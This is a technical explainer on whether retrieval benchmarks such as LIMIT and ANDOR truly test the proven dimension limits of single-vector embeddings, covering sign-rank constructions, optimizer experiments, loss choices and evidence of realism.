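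Most of the 50,000 products in the collection are near misses. Of these, 26,780 fail exactly one category of the query they were built for, 8,000 fail two and 4,000 fail three. Another 9,220 products are random, and the remaining 2,000 are the correct answers.

The team also removed several shortcuts. A near miss always lists some value in the category it fails, because otherwise a model could find the right products by counting how many of the shopper's categories each description mentions. The accepted value in a correct product is a random choice from the query's list, so checking only the first value on the list doesn't work. Correct answers, near misses and random products all follow the same rules for how many categories and values they have, so a model can't use length to tell them apart.

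### The theorem behind ANDOR

Single-vector models have trouble with this rule because an inner product is a sum. Suppose a model counts matching values. That works for a pure OR, since any product with a match beats a product with none. It also works for a pure AND with one value per category, since only a relevant product matches them all. It fails when a rule combines the two. A product with three accepted colors and no accepted material has more matches than a product with one accepted color and one accepted material, but only the second is relevant.

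A single-vector model could use a cleverer method than counting, so a proof has to rule out every possible choice of vectors. An earlier paper, *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (Jayaram, 2026), proved that single vectors sometimes need far more numbers than multi-vector models to approximate those models' scores. But a search engine only has to put documents in the right order. The hard case in that proof uses a rule equivalent to a pure OR, and *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* shows that single vectors of moderate size can rank the documents in that case correctly by counting.

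The new theorem is about ranking. In shopping terms, each product has *N* yes-or-no attributes, and the collection contains every possible combination of them. The attributes fall into equal blocks. A query picks one attribute from each block and asks for it to be either present or absent. It groups these choices into *m* conditions with *L* = 4*m*² options each, and a product is relevant if it satisfies at least one option in every condition. The theorem compares how many numbers each kind of model needs to rank every relevant product above every irrelevant one:

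- A single-vector model needs a dimension of at least 2^Ω(*m*), which means that the requirement grows exponentially with the number of conditions.
- A multi-vector model can do it with a total size that grows only as *m*^6, which is a polynomial.

The first part relies on Alexander Razborov and Alexander Sherstov's 2010 proof that this relevance matrix has an exponentially large sign rank. The LIMIT paper showed that the required embedding dimension differs from the sign rank by at most one.

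The second part has an explicit construction. Each product gets one vector per attribute. The vector for attribute *j* has a 1 in position *j* if the product has that attribute, a −1 if it doesn't, and zeros everywhere else. The query gets one vector per condition. For each of the condition's *L* options, this vector has 1/√*L* in that attribute's position if the shopper wants the attribute and −1/√*L* if the shopper wants it absent.

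The inner product of a query vector and a product vector is then 1/√*L* for an option the product satisfies, −1/√*L* for one it fails, and 0 for an attribute the condition does not mention. Multi-vector scoring keeps only the largest of these values for each condition, which is 1/√*L* if the product satisfies at least one option and 0 if it satisfies none. So extra matches in one condition cannot make up for a failure in another.

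In this paper, a product's final score is the average of its scores on each condition. With *m* conditions, relevant products score 1/√*L*, and irrelevant ones score at most (*m* − 1)/*m* times as much. With two conditions, *L* is 16, so relevant products score 0.25 and irrelevant ones at most 0.125.

The theorem describes how the requirements grow but doesn't give a specific dimension for a test of practical size. Even with two conditions, *N*, the number of attributes, is about 772 million. The team could not use this collection as a benchmark, and they emphasize that ANDOR borrows the proof's rule but not its matrix. The table compares ANDOR with the proof's matrix at a similar number of conditions.

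| | Theorem with eight conditions | ANDOR |
|---|---|---|
| Possible attributes | about 49 billion | 400 |
| Documents | every combination of attributes | 50,000 |
| Options per condition | 256 | 2 to 14 |
| Queries can require an attribute to be absent | yes | no |
| Documents relevant to a query | all but a tiny fraction | 2 |

Nearly every document in the theorem's collection is relevant because a random product has a one-in-two chance of satisfying each of the 256 options, so it almost never fails them all. The exponential requirement comes from this enormous matrix and doesn't automatically apply to a matrix with two relevant products per row.

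### Construction errors to look for

Items can overlap in meaning even after careful cleaning. S and colleagues found that LIMIT's list still included "iced tea" and "black tea", as well as "apple pie" and "apple slices". A model that returns an iced-tea drinker for the black-tea query loses points for a reasonable answer. S and colleagues built Atomic LIMIT to remove such cases. Its items are nouns that the model processes as a single token, chosen to be as different in meaning as possible.

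ANDOR has the same problem. Its price values include "under 25", "under 50" and "under 100". If a shopper accepts only "under 100", the answer key rejects a product that lists only "under 25", although it qualifies. "Navy" and "blue" are separate colors, and "petite" appears in values for fit, size and target user.

A designer can look for overlaps by embedding every item and reading the closest pairs. In the Qwen3 embedding model that S and colleagues tested, the angle between "black tea" and "iced tea" is 33 degrees, and the angle between "feta cheese" and "wrestling" is 62. Someone still has to read the list, because the angles don't show that one price limit implies another.

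Another error is to confine the answers to a small pool of documents. The same 46 people are the answers to all of LIMIT's queries, so a model can raise its score a lot by learning who they are. If it ranked those 46 first in random order, it would get 100% on recall@50 but only about 4% on recall@2. When S and colleagues trained a single-vector model on some of LIMIT's queries and tested it on the rest, it scored similarly, with 100% on recall@50 and 12% on recall@2. The model had apparently become much better at recognizing the pool than at telling its members apart.

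ANDOR avoids this by giving every test query its own two products. A designer who wants LIMIT's dense pattern could instead add decoy groups, whose members share items in the same way but never answer a query. LIMIT's other documents are too different to serve as decoys. They contain only fillers, the roughly 850 items that no query uses. These are spread over almost 50,000 documents, so each filler appears about 2,800 times, while each queried item appears only twice.

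Fillers can also create accidental matches. If LIMIT's fillers came from the whole list of 1,850 items, each queried item would appear in about 1,300 extra documents, all of them marked wrong in the answer key. Drawing fillers only from unused items prevents this.

ANDOR has no unused values to draw from, because its queries cover the whole vocabulary. Under the paper's sampling rules, a random product would satisfy about ten of the 1,000 widest queries by chance. The team therefore checked every product against all 1,000. If a product matched a query it shouldn't have, they redrew some of its values and checked again, and they discarded it if it still had an unintended match. Any designer can run a similar check by recomputing all the labels from the finished documents and comparing them with the intended ones.

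Finally, keyword matching may be enough to recover the labels. In LIMIT, the item in the query appears word for word in the two correct documents. Weller and colleagues built a keyword method that treats each item as a single word, and it got every query right. This result is useful for a test of embedding dimension because it confirms that the answer key is consistent and that the task needs no difficult reasoning. But the designer would be wrong to present such a benchmark as a test of language understanding.

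Bracher and Vakulenko (2026), in *Generative Retrieval Overcomes Limitations of Dense Retrieval but Struggles with Identifier Ambiguity*, removed the shortcut by creating LIMIT-H, a version with added documents that share words with the correct ones but mean something different. BM25's recall@2 fell from 86% on LIMIT to 21% on LIMIT-H. The added documents make the task more like ordinary search, but they also introduce a second possible cause of failure for single-vector models. A low score on LIMIT-H is therefore weaker evidence of a dimension limit than a low score on LIMIT.

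A program can also recover ANDOR's labels from exact words, but only if it applies the AND-of-ORs rule category by category. Counting matching words is unreliable because a near miss with several accepted values in one category can match more words than a correct product.

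## Checking that the test really lies beyond the limit

A test can have correct labels and clear wording and still be one the models could pass. The theorems behind LIMIT and ANDOR cover infinite families of relevance matrices, but a designer builds one finite matrix. If that matrix needs fewer dimensions than the tested models have, a low score has a cause other than the proven limit.

A designer should first look for an arrangement of vectors that answers every query, because a single one proves that the instance lies within the limit. Such an arrangement is usually easier to find than a lower bound for that exact matrix, which a designer would need to prove that the instance lies beyond the limit.

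### Counting the queries

A relevance matrix never needs more dimensions than it has queries. Each query can have its own axis, with a document's entry on that axis being 1 if the document answers the query and −1 if it doesn't. The inner product of a query and a document is then that entry, so every relevant document scores above every irrelevant one. All document vectors have the same length, so scaling them to length one doesn't change the ranking.

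LIMIT has 1,000 queries, and the six single-vector models that Weller and colleagues tested have between 1,024 and 4,096 dimensions at full size. Each model therefore has more dimensions than there are queries, which is enough for some arrangement of vectors to get all of LIMIT right. This check takes a minute and doesn't require reading the queries.

### Five dimensions are enough for LIMIT

The dimension actually needed is far lower. It is within one of the sign rank, which is the lowest rank of any matrix with the required pattern of plus and minus signs. A 1985 result by Noga Alon, Péter Frankl and Vojtěch Rödl implies that the sign rank is at most 2*k* + 1 when each query has at most *k* relevant documents. S and colleagues applied that result to LIMIT in March 2026. The proof for *n* documents follows.

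1. Number the documents from 1 to *n* in any order. Give document *j* the vector (1, *j*, *j*², …, *j*^(2*k*)), which has 2*k* + 1 entries.
2. Take any query and write out its row of signs in that order. The pluses form at most *k* unbroken runs, and each run has at most two ends, so the sign changes at most 2*k* times along the row.
3. Build a polynomial with a root halfway between the two documents at each change, and choose its overall sign to match document 1. It changes sign exactly where the row does, so it is positive at the relevant documents and negative at all the others.
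4. This polynomial has degree at most 2*k*, so it has at most 2*k* + 1 coefficients. Use them as the query vector. The query's inner product with document *j* is then the value of the polynomial at *j*.

One set of document vectors works for every possible query. LIMIT has two relevant documents per query, so five dimensions are enough.

Suppose that persons 3 and 7 of the 46 like quokkas. The signs change at 2.5, 3.5, 6.5 and 7.5, which gives the polynomial

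*G*(*x*) = −(*x* − 2.5)(*x* − 3.5)(*x* − 6.5)(*x* − 7.5) = −426.5625 + 415*x* − 141.5*x*² + 20*x*³ − *x*⁴.

The query vector is therefore (−426.5625, 415, −141.5, 20, −1). Person 3's vector is (1, 3, 9, 27, 81), so the inner product is −426.5625 + 1,245 − 1,273.5 + 540 − 81 = 3.9375. The table gives scores for some of the other people.

| Person | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
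| Score | −18.6 | **3.9** | −6.6 | −14.1 | −6.6 | **3.9** | −18.6 | −2,811,487 |

Only persons 3 and 7 have positive scores. Scaling the vectors to length one divides each score by a positive number, so the signs stay the same and these two still come first. The other 49,954 people in the full version of LIMIT can all share position 47, where every such polynomial is negative.

S and colleagues point out that the result also covers many tests with a larger number of relevant documents per query. If the score depends only on whether the first *k* results are relevant, the designer can pick *k* relevant documents for each query and ignore the rest. A test that checks whether the first ten results are relevant therefore needs at most 21 dimensions.

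In 2016, Alon, Shay Moran and Amir Yehudayoff showed that the bound is exact when the queries cover every set of *k* documents and there are at least 3*k* + 1 documents. For LIMIT, we can show geometrically that three dimensions are too few. By Radon's theorem, any five points in three-dimensional space can be divided into two groups that no plane separates. This applies to the points representing five people who are all paired with one another in the queries. The smaller group has one or two members, and some LIMIT query has exactly those members of the five among its answers. Ranking the documents correctly for that query would require a plane between the two groups, so at least one query must fail.

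LIMIT therefore lies beyond a proven limit, but only for embeddings with three dimensions or fewer. Weller and colleagues also tested shortened versions of the models' embeddings, but only one was this short: Google's Gemini embedding model cut to two dimensions. On the 46-document version, it had a recall@2 of 4.2%, about the same as a random ordering. At eight dimensions, where the limit no longer applies, it scored 4.9%.

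The packing bound is no stricter, although it also requires a score gap, γ. At γ = 0.1, it gives a minimum of 3 dimensions for all pairs of 46 documents and 9 for all pairs of 50,000. Even at γ = 1, the largest value the definition allows, LIMIT's 1,000 queries would need only 10 dimensions.

### Whether small embeddings are too fragile to count

A defender of LIMIT can reply that the five-dimensional embedding is unusable because its scores are too close together. In the quokka example, with all vectors scaled to length one, person 7 scores about 0.0000027 and person 8 about −0.0000073. The gap is 0.00001, while γ = 0.1 requires 0.2.

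If the documents are spaced evenly between −1 and 1, instead of at 1 to 46, every query has a guaranteed margin. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* proves that relevant documents then score at least *m* and irrelevant ones at most −*m*, where *m* is about (2*n*)^(−2*k*) × (2*k*)^(−1/4). When each query has two relevant documents out of 46, *m* is about 10^−8, roughly the size of the rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic. Rewording a query or compressing the vectors could easily change the scores by more than that.

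This is a good objection to using five dimensions, but the tested models have at least 1,024. With 47 dimensions, each of the 46 people who are correct answers to queries can have their own axis, and everyone else can share the last one. Each query can then point halfway between the axes of its two answers, so that both answers score 0.71 and every other document scores 0. This gap is larger than the packing bound requires at its standard setting.

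| Arrangement for LIMIT | Dimensions | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 5 | at least about 0.00000002 |
| One axis per person who answers a query | 47 | 0.71 |
| One axis per query | 1,000 | 0.06 |
| One axis per item | 1,850 | 0.14 |

A program could compute the last arrangement from the text alone. S and colleagues describe it for any test whose documents are lists. A document's vector has equal entries on the axes of its 48 items and zeros elsewhere, and a query's vector has a single 1 on the axis of its item. This also works for queries outside the test if they ask about items on the list. Five of the six tested models have more than 1,850 dimensions, and the sixth, Snowflake's Arctic Embed, has 1,024.

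All these arrangements place the document vectors by hand. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) measured the best recall that existing document vectors could support and found that they also leave room for high recall.

### How much dimension a good margin needs

One axis per document is impractical for a collection of a billion, so it matters how fast the required dimension grows with the number of documents, *n*. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* proves that a dimension proportional to *k* log *n* is enough to get close to the best margin possible in any number of dimensions. For the same *k*, going from a million documents to a trillion would only double that dimension.

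The proof starts from an arrangement with the best possible margin *m*, in as many dimensions as it takes, and compresses it.

1. Fix a query and reverse the vector of every irrelevant document. A query vector with margin *m* exists exactly when every weighted average of the resulting vectors has length at least *m*. The proof can therefore work with the document vectors alone.
2. There are infinitely many weighted averages, but each one lies close to a plain average of only *T* of the vectors, with repeats allowed. A *T* proportional to 1/*m*² is enough.
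3. There are at most (2*n*)^*T* such plain averages. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, some projection to a dimension proportional to the logarithm of that number, which is *T* log 2*n*, nearly preserves all their lengths.
4. The averages are still long enough after the projection, so by step 1 suitable query vectors exist in the smaller space.

When the queries cover every set of *k* documents, the best margin *m* is about 1/(2√*k*), so 1/*m*² is proportional to *k* and the dimension is proportional to *k* log *n*. The paper also proves a matching lower bound, showing that a margin of this size requires a dimension at least proportional to *k* log(*n*/*k*). Dimension limits what embeddings can represent, but the required dimension grows very slowly with the size of the collection.

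Like the theorems it responds to, this result applies to a family of instances and is of little use for a single small one. With the constants in the proof, reaching half the best margin for 46 documents would take millions of dimensions, although giving each document its own axis achieves a better margin with only 46 dimensions. The theorem is useful for predicting how the required number of dimensions grows, while the arrangements in the table settle the case of LIMIT.

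The margin γ has a ceiling of 1/(2√*k*) in any dimension, because a query vector of length one has to point partly toward each of its *k* relevant documents. The ceiling is about 0.05 at *k* = 100 and about 0.016 at *k* = 1,000, so no embedding of any size can reach γ = 0.1 for all sets of 100 or 1,000 documents in a large collection. Weller and colleagues use the packing bound to calculate that sets of 1,000 from a million documents need at least 3,296 dimensions at γ = 0.1. This lower bound is valid, but no number of dimensions would be enough. If γ is set to the ceiling instead, the packing bound gives about 1,900 dimensions, fewer than several of the tested models have.

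### Optimizing the vectors directly

Weller and colleagues also looked for the limit by experiment. They made one query for each pair of documents and had an optimizer adjust free embeddings to fit the correct answers. They regarded this as the best case for any embedding model, because no encoder has to compute the embeddings from text or handle new queries. For each embedding dimension, they added documents one at a time until the optimizer could no longer get every query right.

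They ran this for 4 to 45 dimensions and fitted a cubic curve to the breaking points, where *d* is the dimension:

*n* = −10.5322 + 4.0309*d* + 0.0520*d*² + 0.0037*d*³.

The curve fits the measurements very closely (*r*² = 0.999), and they extended it to the dimensions of real models.

| Dimensions | Documents at the breaking point | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 | measured |
| 12 | 47 | measured |
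| 20 | 120 | measured |
| 45 | 626 | measured |
| 512 | 500,000 | extrapolated |
| 1,024 | 4 million | extrapolated |
| 4,096 | 250 million | extrapolated |

The dimension in the last row is about 90 times the largest that Weller and colleagues measured. Even if the extrapolation holds, LIMIT is well within the limit. Twelve dimensions were enough for all pairs of 46 documents, and on the fitted curve about 233 would be enough for all pairs of 50,000. Weller and colleagues acknowledge the result for 46 documents and write that the models' failure on that version suggests "other architectural weaknesses."

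They also argue that if the optimizer cannot solve a task with free vectors, no real model will. The row for five dimensions contradicts this. The optimizer failed at 14 documents even though a solution exists. The polynomial construction handles any number of documents in five dimensions, and at 14 its guaranteed margin is about a millionth, which ordinary arithmetic can represent.

A successful run proves that the dimension is sufficient, because it produces the vectors. Proving that the dimension is too small requires a lower bound, since a failed run alone is not enough.

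### Why a different loss function moves the limit

An optimizer reduces a loss, a number that measures how wrong the current vectors are. Weller and colleagues used InfoNCE, the usual loss for text embeddings. For each query, it converts the scores of all documents into shares that add up to one, and the loss is lower when the relevant documents have a larger share.

*Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* repeats the experiment with InfoNCE and with the sigmoid loss, which some image-and-text models use. The runs used pairs drawn from 20 to 240 documents, in 5 to 30 dimensions, with 100,000 training steps each. The InfoNCE results were consistent with the original curve, on which 240 documents take 29 dimensions. With the sigmoid loss, training succeeded in about five dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents. Results were similar for sets of three documents.

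The sigmoid loss treats each query-document pair as a separate yes-or-no question. It pushes the pair's score above a cutoff if the document is relevant and below it otherwise. Once the total loss falls below log 2, every relevant document must score above the cutoff and every irrelevant one below it, as the task requires.

InfoNCE is a poorer match when a query has two answers. In the repeat experiment's version, each relevant document should have a large share of its own, but the two compete, so the loss can never reach zero. If the two documents' scores differ at all, the loss grows without limit as training sharpens the differences between shares. This version therefore penalizes many correct arrangements, including the polynomial one, where the two answers to the quokka query have very different scores once the vectors are scaled to length one.

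The formula that Weller and colleagues print adds the two shares together first. This removes the competition but creates a different mismatch, because one relevant document with a very high score can bring the loss close to zero while the other ranks below irrelevant documents.

In an appendix, Weller and colleagues cite earlier work that needed fewer dimensions with the sigmoid loss. They reply that InfoNCE pushes toward the widest possible margin, and that developers of text embeddings almost never use the sigmoid loss because it performs worse. The repeat experiment weakens the point about margins, because the sigmoid loss also produced consistently larger margins than InfoNCE. The point about practice is stronger. If developers keep training with InfoNCE, the curve may describe a real obstacle for their models. But the obstacle would be one of learnability, and a different training method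 might remove it.

The curve therefore depends on the training method as well as on geometry. Anyone who uses free embeddings to check a benchmark should try several losses and, if a solution is known, start some runs from it.

### The status of ANDOR's test set

ANDOR uses its theorem's rule with a different relevance matrix, so its test set needs the same check. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* acknowledges that five dimensions are enough for the test queries, since each has exactly two relevant products. It adds that this result only guarantees that an embedding exists. The result assumes that the whole relevance matrix is known in advance, and it gives no way to learn vectors from the text of queries and products. The paper bases its claim about real models on experiments instead.

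The training queries have many more answers, 208 on average in the narrowest set, so the five-dimensional result does not apply to them. But each training set has only 800 queries, so 800 dimensions are enough, and all the single-vector models in the study have at least 1,024.

Another check is to compare the benchmark's nine test versions. All have the same products and the same two correct answers to each query, so they share a relevance matrix, and a set of vectors that solves one version solves them all. The required dimension therefore can't explain why recall falls on the versions where shoppers accept more values per category. The authors suggest that these versions are harder because a model has to represent more alternatives at once, but they leave the question to future work.

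### Tests with a proof for every item

Some benchmarks for graph neural networks avoid this problem because the designer can check each item separately. If the Weisfeiler–Leman procedure gives two graphs the same color counts, and all nodes start with the same features, no standard graph network can tell the graphs apart, whatever its depth, width or training data. The procedure runs very quickly, and matching counts prove that the pair lies beyond the limit.

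Ralph Abboud and colleagues built EXP in 2021 from 600 such pairs. Each graph encodes a logical formula, and the network has to determine whether some setting of the variables makes the formula true. In every pair, the answer is yes for one graph and no for the other. A standard network gives both graphs the same answer, so it gets exactly one right. The theorem thus implies a score of exactly 50%, whereas the theorems about embeddings only rule out a perfect score.

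When Abboud and colleagues also gave the nodes random starting features, which takes the network outside the class that the proof covers, accuracy rose above 90%. The task was therefore learnable, and the earlier failure was due to the limit proven in the theorem.

BREC, which Yanbo Wang and Muhan Zhang introduced in 2023, has 400 pairs of graphs that the basic procedure can't distinguish. Stronger versions of the procedure can't distinguish some of these pairs either, so the benchmark can test more powerful networks. A network passes a pair if it gives the two graphs different outputs. Rounding errors can make the outputs differ slightly even for two copies of the same graph with the nodes in a different order, so the benchmark counts a difference only if it clearly exceeds that noise.

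Document search has no equivalent check for single queries, because any query can be satisfied on its own. The limit comes from serving many queries with the same document vectors, so a designer has to certify the whole matrix. One tool is a theorem Jürgen Forster published in 2002. For a matrix of signs with *q* rows and *n* columns, the sign rank is at least √(*qn*) divided by the largest singular value, the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Standard software can compute this bound, but for all pairs of 46 documents it is only about 1.1, which rules out almost nothing.

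The theorem is most useful when any two queries agree on exactly half of the documents. With *n* queries and *n* documents, it then guarantees a sign rank of at least √*n*. Proving that a test is beyond 1,024-dimensional embeddings this way takes more than a million queries and as many documents. Alon, Frankl and Rödl proved in 1985 that some matrices with *n* queries and *n* documents need at least *n*/32 dimensions, which would reduce the test to about 33,000 of each. Their counting argument shows that such matrices exist but doesn't identify one. A random matrix would almost certainly qualify, but each document would be relevant to about half of the queries. In LIMIT's format, every person's document would have to list more than 16,000 things the person likes.

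## Judging the claim that the task is realistic

A test whose documents each list 16,000 likes might be provably beyond a real model's limit, but people don't search documents like that. Designers who want their results to matter in practice choose more ordinary tasks, even if the proof then fits less closely. Weller and colleagues describe LIMIT as a realistic dataset, and *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* presents ANDOR as a realistic benchmark. "Realistic" can mean at least four things here, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

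### Four claims and the evidence each one needs

Psychologists call the general issue construct validity, or how well a test score supports claims about what the test is supposed to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*. Some of the kinds of validity they list correspond roughly to the four claims.

| Claim | Related kind of validity | Evidence that would support it |
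|---|---|---|
| Natural wording: the sentences read like ones people write | Face validity | Readers' judgments, or a comparison with real queries and documents |
| Real structure: people make requests with the same logical form | Ecological validity | Examples from search logs or working systems |
| Frequency: the hard combinations occur often enough to matter | Content validity | Counts from a representative sample of searches |
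| Prediction: models that score higher on the test do better at real work | Predictive validity | Scores for the same models on both |

A designer can establish one claim about a task's realism without establishing the others. The abstract problem of state tracking, for example, arises naturally in code and chess, but that doesn't show how often users need a model to track a very long sequence.

Benchmarks often have weak evidence of realism. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only constructed tasks. About 53% of the papers offered some evidence of construct validity, and 31% compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting. These percentages are approximate because a single reviewer coded most of the papers, and agreement was only moderate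 on the 46 that two people coded.

Weller and colleagues argue that their task has natural wording and a realistic structure and, less directly, that it comes up often. They also report a comparison that found no clear relationship between scores on their benchmark and performance on other tasks. The ANDOR paper argues mainly that its task has a realistic structure. It adds that searches like those in ANDOR are common in retail, but gives no figures, and it doesn't test whether ANDOR scores predict performance on other tasks.

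### Natural wording

Weller and colleagues kept LIMIT's documents short and limited each query to one item, partly to make the task realistic. The resulting sentences are grammatical and easy to understand.

S and colleagues agree that LIMIT's sentences are valid and even natural English, but object that real documents rarely consist of a long list of unrelated items. This is their impression, not a count. Some real documents are made of lists, such as recipes, inventories and résumés, but the items in them usually belong together, whereas a LIMIT document can put quokkas next to the Los Angeles Rams.

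The popularity of the items is also odd, because no real population would have a thousand items with two fans each, hundreds more with about 2,800 each, and none in between.

ANDOR's products are stranger. One correct answer in the paper is a hoodie, a jacket and a vest at once. It belongs to the value, midrange and luxury price tiers and has a front zip, a side zip and no closure. The descriptions come from a template filled with randomly chosen values, so each phrase is ordinary but the product could not exist.

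Such oddities also make unfamiliar input a more likely explanation for low scores, which fine-tuning on similar documents can test.

### Logical structure in real use

Weller and colleagues cite two other benchmarks as evidence that real searches call for unusual combinations of documents. QUEST joins categories with logical operators, and a designer could join any other categories the same way. BrowseComp, a test for AI agents that search the web, has five or more conditions per question, including numerical ranges. They argue that with the right operators, a query can pick out any set of documents, provided the documents contain enough detail.

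Both examples show that researchers consider such queries important, but they are weaker evidence that people make them. Malaviya, Shaw and colleagues (2023) generated the 3,357 queries in *QUEST* automatically by combining the names of Wikipedia categories. Crowdworkers then paraphrased the queries and checked that they sounded natural and fluent. This supports the claim that the wording is natural, but a program chose which categories to combine. One resulting query, "Moths or Insects or Arthropods of Guadeloupe", is redundant because moths are insects and insects are arthropods.

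BrowseComp's designers also meant it to be challenging, so its long lists of conditions reflect their choices. An agent can split a five-condition question into several simple searches, so that the embedding model never receives all five conditions together. *Reproducing Complex Set-Compositional Information Retrieval* predicts that agents will put more pressure on the search engine, arguing that they often rewrite a user's request as a series of logical queries, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

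These examples also differ from LIMIT, which contains no logical operators and gets its unusual combinations from the documents instead. If users do send complex logical queries, the theorem is more relevant to practice, but LIMIT's one-item queries are no more representative.

The case for realism is stronger for ANDOR. A shopper who ticks "black" and "navy" under color and "linen" under material wants items that are black or navy and also linen, which is the kind of rule ANDOR uses. The paper cites three works on faceted search, which uses such filters, as evidence that this structure is common.

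But a shop can apply those filters exactly by looking up each product's attributes in a database. The ANDOR team computes its answer key in much the same way, with one comparison per category. So the logic is realistic, but the benchmark gives an embedding model a job that a database can do. The task would be more realistic if shoppers described all their requirements to an assistant in a sentence, though the assistant could still convert that sentence into filters.

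### How often the hard combinations occur

Weller and colleagues address frequency by counting the sets of documents users could ask for. QUEST has about 325,000 documents and 20 relevant documents per query, which allows about 7 × 10^91 different sets of 20. Its 3,357 queries test almost none of them. They attribute this low coverage to the cost of writing and judging queries, and argue that test sets should ideally cover many sets of documents because users will ask for many.

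But users will also ask for only a tiny share. If eight billion people each made one search per second for a century, they would make about 2.5 × 10^19 searches. The size of the untested remainder is therefore weak evidence of how well a model serves its users. The documents that answer a real query usually share a subject. If people instead chose documents at random, the size of the remainder would matter, because results on the tested queries would be of little use in predicting the result on the next one.

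The large number of sets also gives only a modest packing bound, because the bound depends on the number's logarithm. With a margin of γ = 0.1, all 7 × 10^91 sets require at least 89 dimensions. A real model may need many more, but the models tested on LIMIT have over ten times that minimum.

Existing test sets contain few overlapping combinations. Of the four that Weller and colleagues compared with LIMIT, the one with the most overlap has queries with detailed instructions. This fits their prediction that such queries will connect previously unrelated documents. But low overlap in a test set doesn't prove that overlap is rare in practice, because a few hundred queries about a huge collection will seldom share answers even if users' millions of queries often do.

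*Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* provides more direct evidence by measuring the recall that existing document vectors could support. For each test query, it uses a ranking support vector machine, which searches for a query vector whose inner product with every relevant document is higher than with every irrelevant one. The recall this method achieves is a lower bound on what the document vectors allow.

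The study covered 20 datasets: LIMIT; twelve from BRIGHT, whose queries require reasoning; and seven from BEIR, a widely used collection of search tests in different fields. The document vectors allowed recall of at least 95% on nearly all the datasets, even with the 768-dimensional vectors of a small model, but the models' own query vectors rarely reached 50%. As *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* concludes, the number of dimensions rarely limits performance on these tests.

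The clear exception was TREC-COVID, a search of medical papers where the median query has 529 relevant documents. The averages for the other datasets range from about 1 to 42. In hundreds of dimensions, a query vector can usually pick out any handful of well-spread documents, whether or not they are related. The study therefore shows that small answer sets seldom cause problems, but it doesn't show that users avoid unusual combinations. The number of dimensions is more likely to matter in searches with hundreds or thousands of answers, such as a lawyer's search for every document that bears on a case. Counting those searches would give better evidence of how often the problem occurs than counting the possible sets.

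Judging whether ANDOR's task is realistic requires knowing how many filters shoppers use and how many values they accept in each. The test queries cover seven to nine categories and accept 16 to 41 values in total in the narrowest version and 72 to 113 in the widest. The paper gives no comparable figures for real shoppers, but a shop could get them from its logs. If most shoppers use two or three filters, ANDOR tests an extreme case.

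### Whether scores predict performance elsewhere

If LIMIT exposes a limit that matters in ordinary search, increasing the embedding dimension should help there too. In *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval*, Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) tested how much larger embeddings help. They trained 13 models from two families, with 4 million to 1 billion parameters, each at several embedding dimensions from 32 to 28,672. Both the training data and the main tests consisted mostly of web search questions.

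Their main measure is contrastive entropy, which is lower when a model clearly separates a relevant passage from 256 random ones. For each model, they fitted the curve

*L*(*D*) = *A*/*D*^α + δ,

where *D* is the embedding dimension and δ is the error that remains however large *D* becomes. For a BERT model with 41 million parameters, the fit on one of the main tests was nearly perfect, with *A* = 158.77, α = 1.48 and δ = 0.341. This gives the following values:

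| Embedding dimension | 32 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive entropy on the fitted curve | 1.28 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

The other BERT models followed a similar pattern, improving sharply up to 256 dimensions and very little beyond 1,024. On one test, a smaller model with about 8,000 dimensions did worse than the model discussed above with 256. Results were less regular on two tasks that differed from the training data, one involving legal questions and the other descriptions of research papers. Larger embeddings usually helped, but several BERT models got worse at finding papers as the dimension grew.

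On the 46-document version of LIMIT, by contrast, the E5-Mistral model's recall@2 rose from 15.3% at 256 dimensions to 29.5% at 4,096. The comparison is imperfect because Weller and colleagues shortened the embeddings of a finished model, while Killingback and colleagues trained a new version for each length. Still, extra dimensions seem to improve LIMIT scores but make little difference to the average web search.

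An average can hide rare failures, though. Killingback and colleagues suggest that common features need only a moderate number of dimensions and that the remaining dimensions help with infrequent features. Random passages are also easier to reject than near misses. Their results are therefore evidence against a widespread problem with dimension, but they don't rule out unusual queries on which it matters.

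Weller and colleagues compared models' scores on LIMIT and BEIR and found no obvious correlation. They note that other researchers have often described models as overfitted to BEIR. BEIR isn't fully realistic either. *Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks* (2025) criticizes it for including an unrealistic task whose documents are answers written for particular questions. Such answers tend to repeat the question's words, which probably inflates scores.

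A narrow range of BEIR scores could also hide a relationship between LIMIT and BEIR, because large differences on LIMIT can't predict much if the models hardly differ on BEIR. *UIBK-Embedding* (2026) lists five mid-sized models with BEIR averages between 55.5 and 57.6, and single-vector models with recall@2 from 19.0% to 54.3% on the 46-document version of LIMIT.

QUEST is a more revealing comparison because Weller and colleagues use it to argue that realistic queries pose a difficulty like LIMIT's. *Reproducing Complex Set-Compositional Information Retrieval* ran the same 13 systems on QUEST and LIMIT. The table shows recall@100 for some of these systems.

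| System | Type | QUEST | LIMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | keyword | 19.7% | 96.4% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | multi-vector | 29.4% | 93.0% |
| Contriever | single-vector | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| GritLM 7B | single-vector | 41.9% | 9.7% |
| E5-base-v2 | single-vector | 31.8% | 3.8% |
| LogiCol | E5-base-v2 with extra training on logical queries | 41.9% | 1.5% |

Across all 13 systems, the rank correlation between the two tests is about −0.35, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. For the six general-purpose single-vector models it is about 0.26, but six models are far too few to distinguish that figure from zero. The last two rows especially weaken the claim that scores on one test predict scores on the other. Training E5-base-v2 on logical queries raised its QUEST score by ten points, while its LIMIT score fell by more than half.

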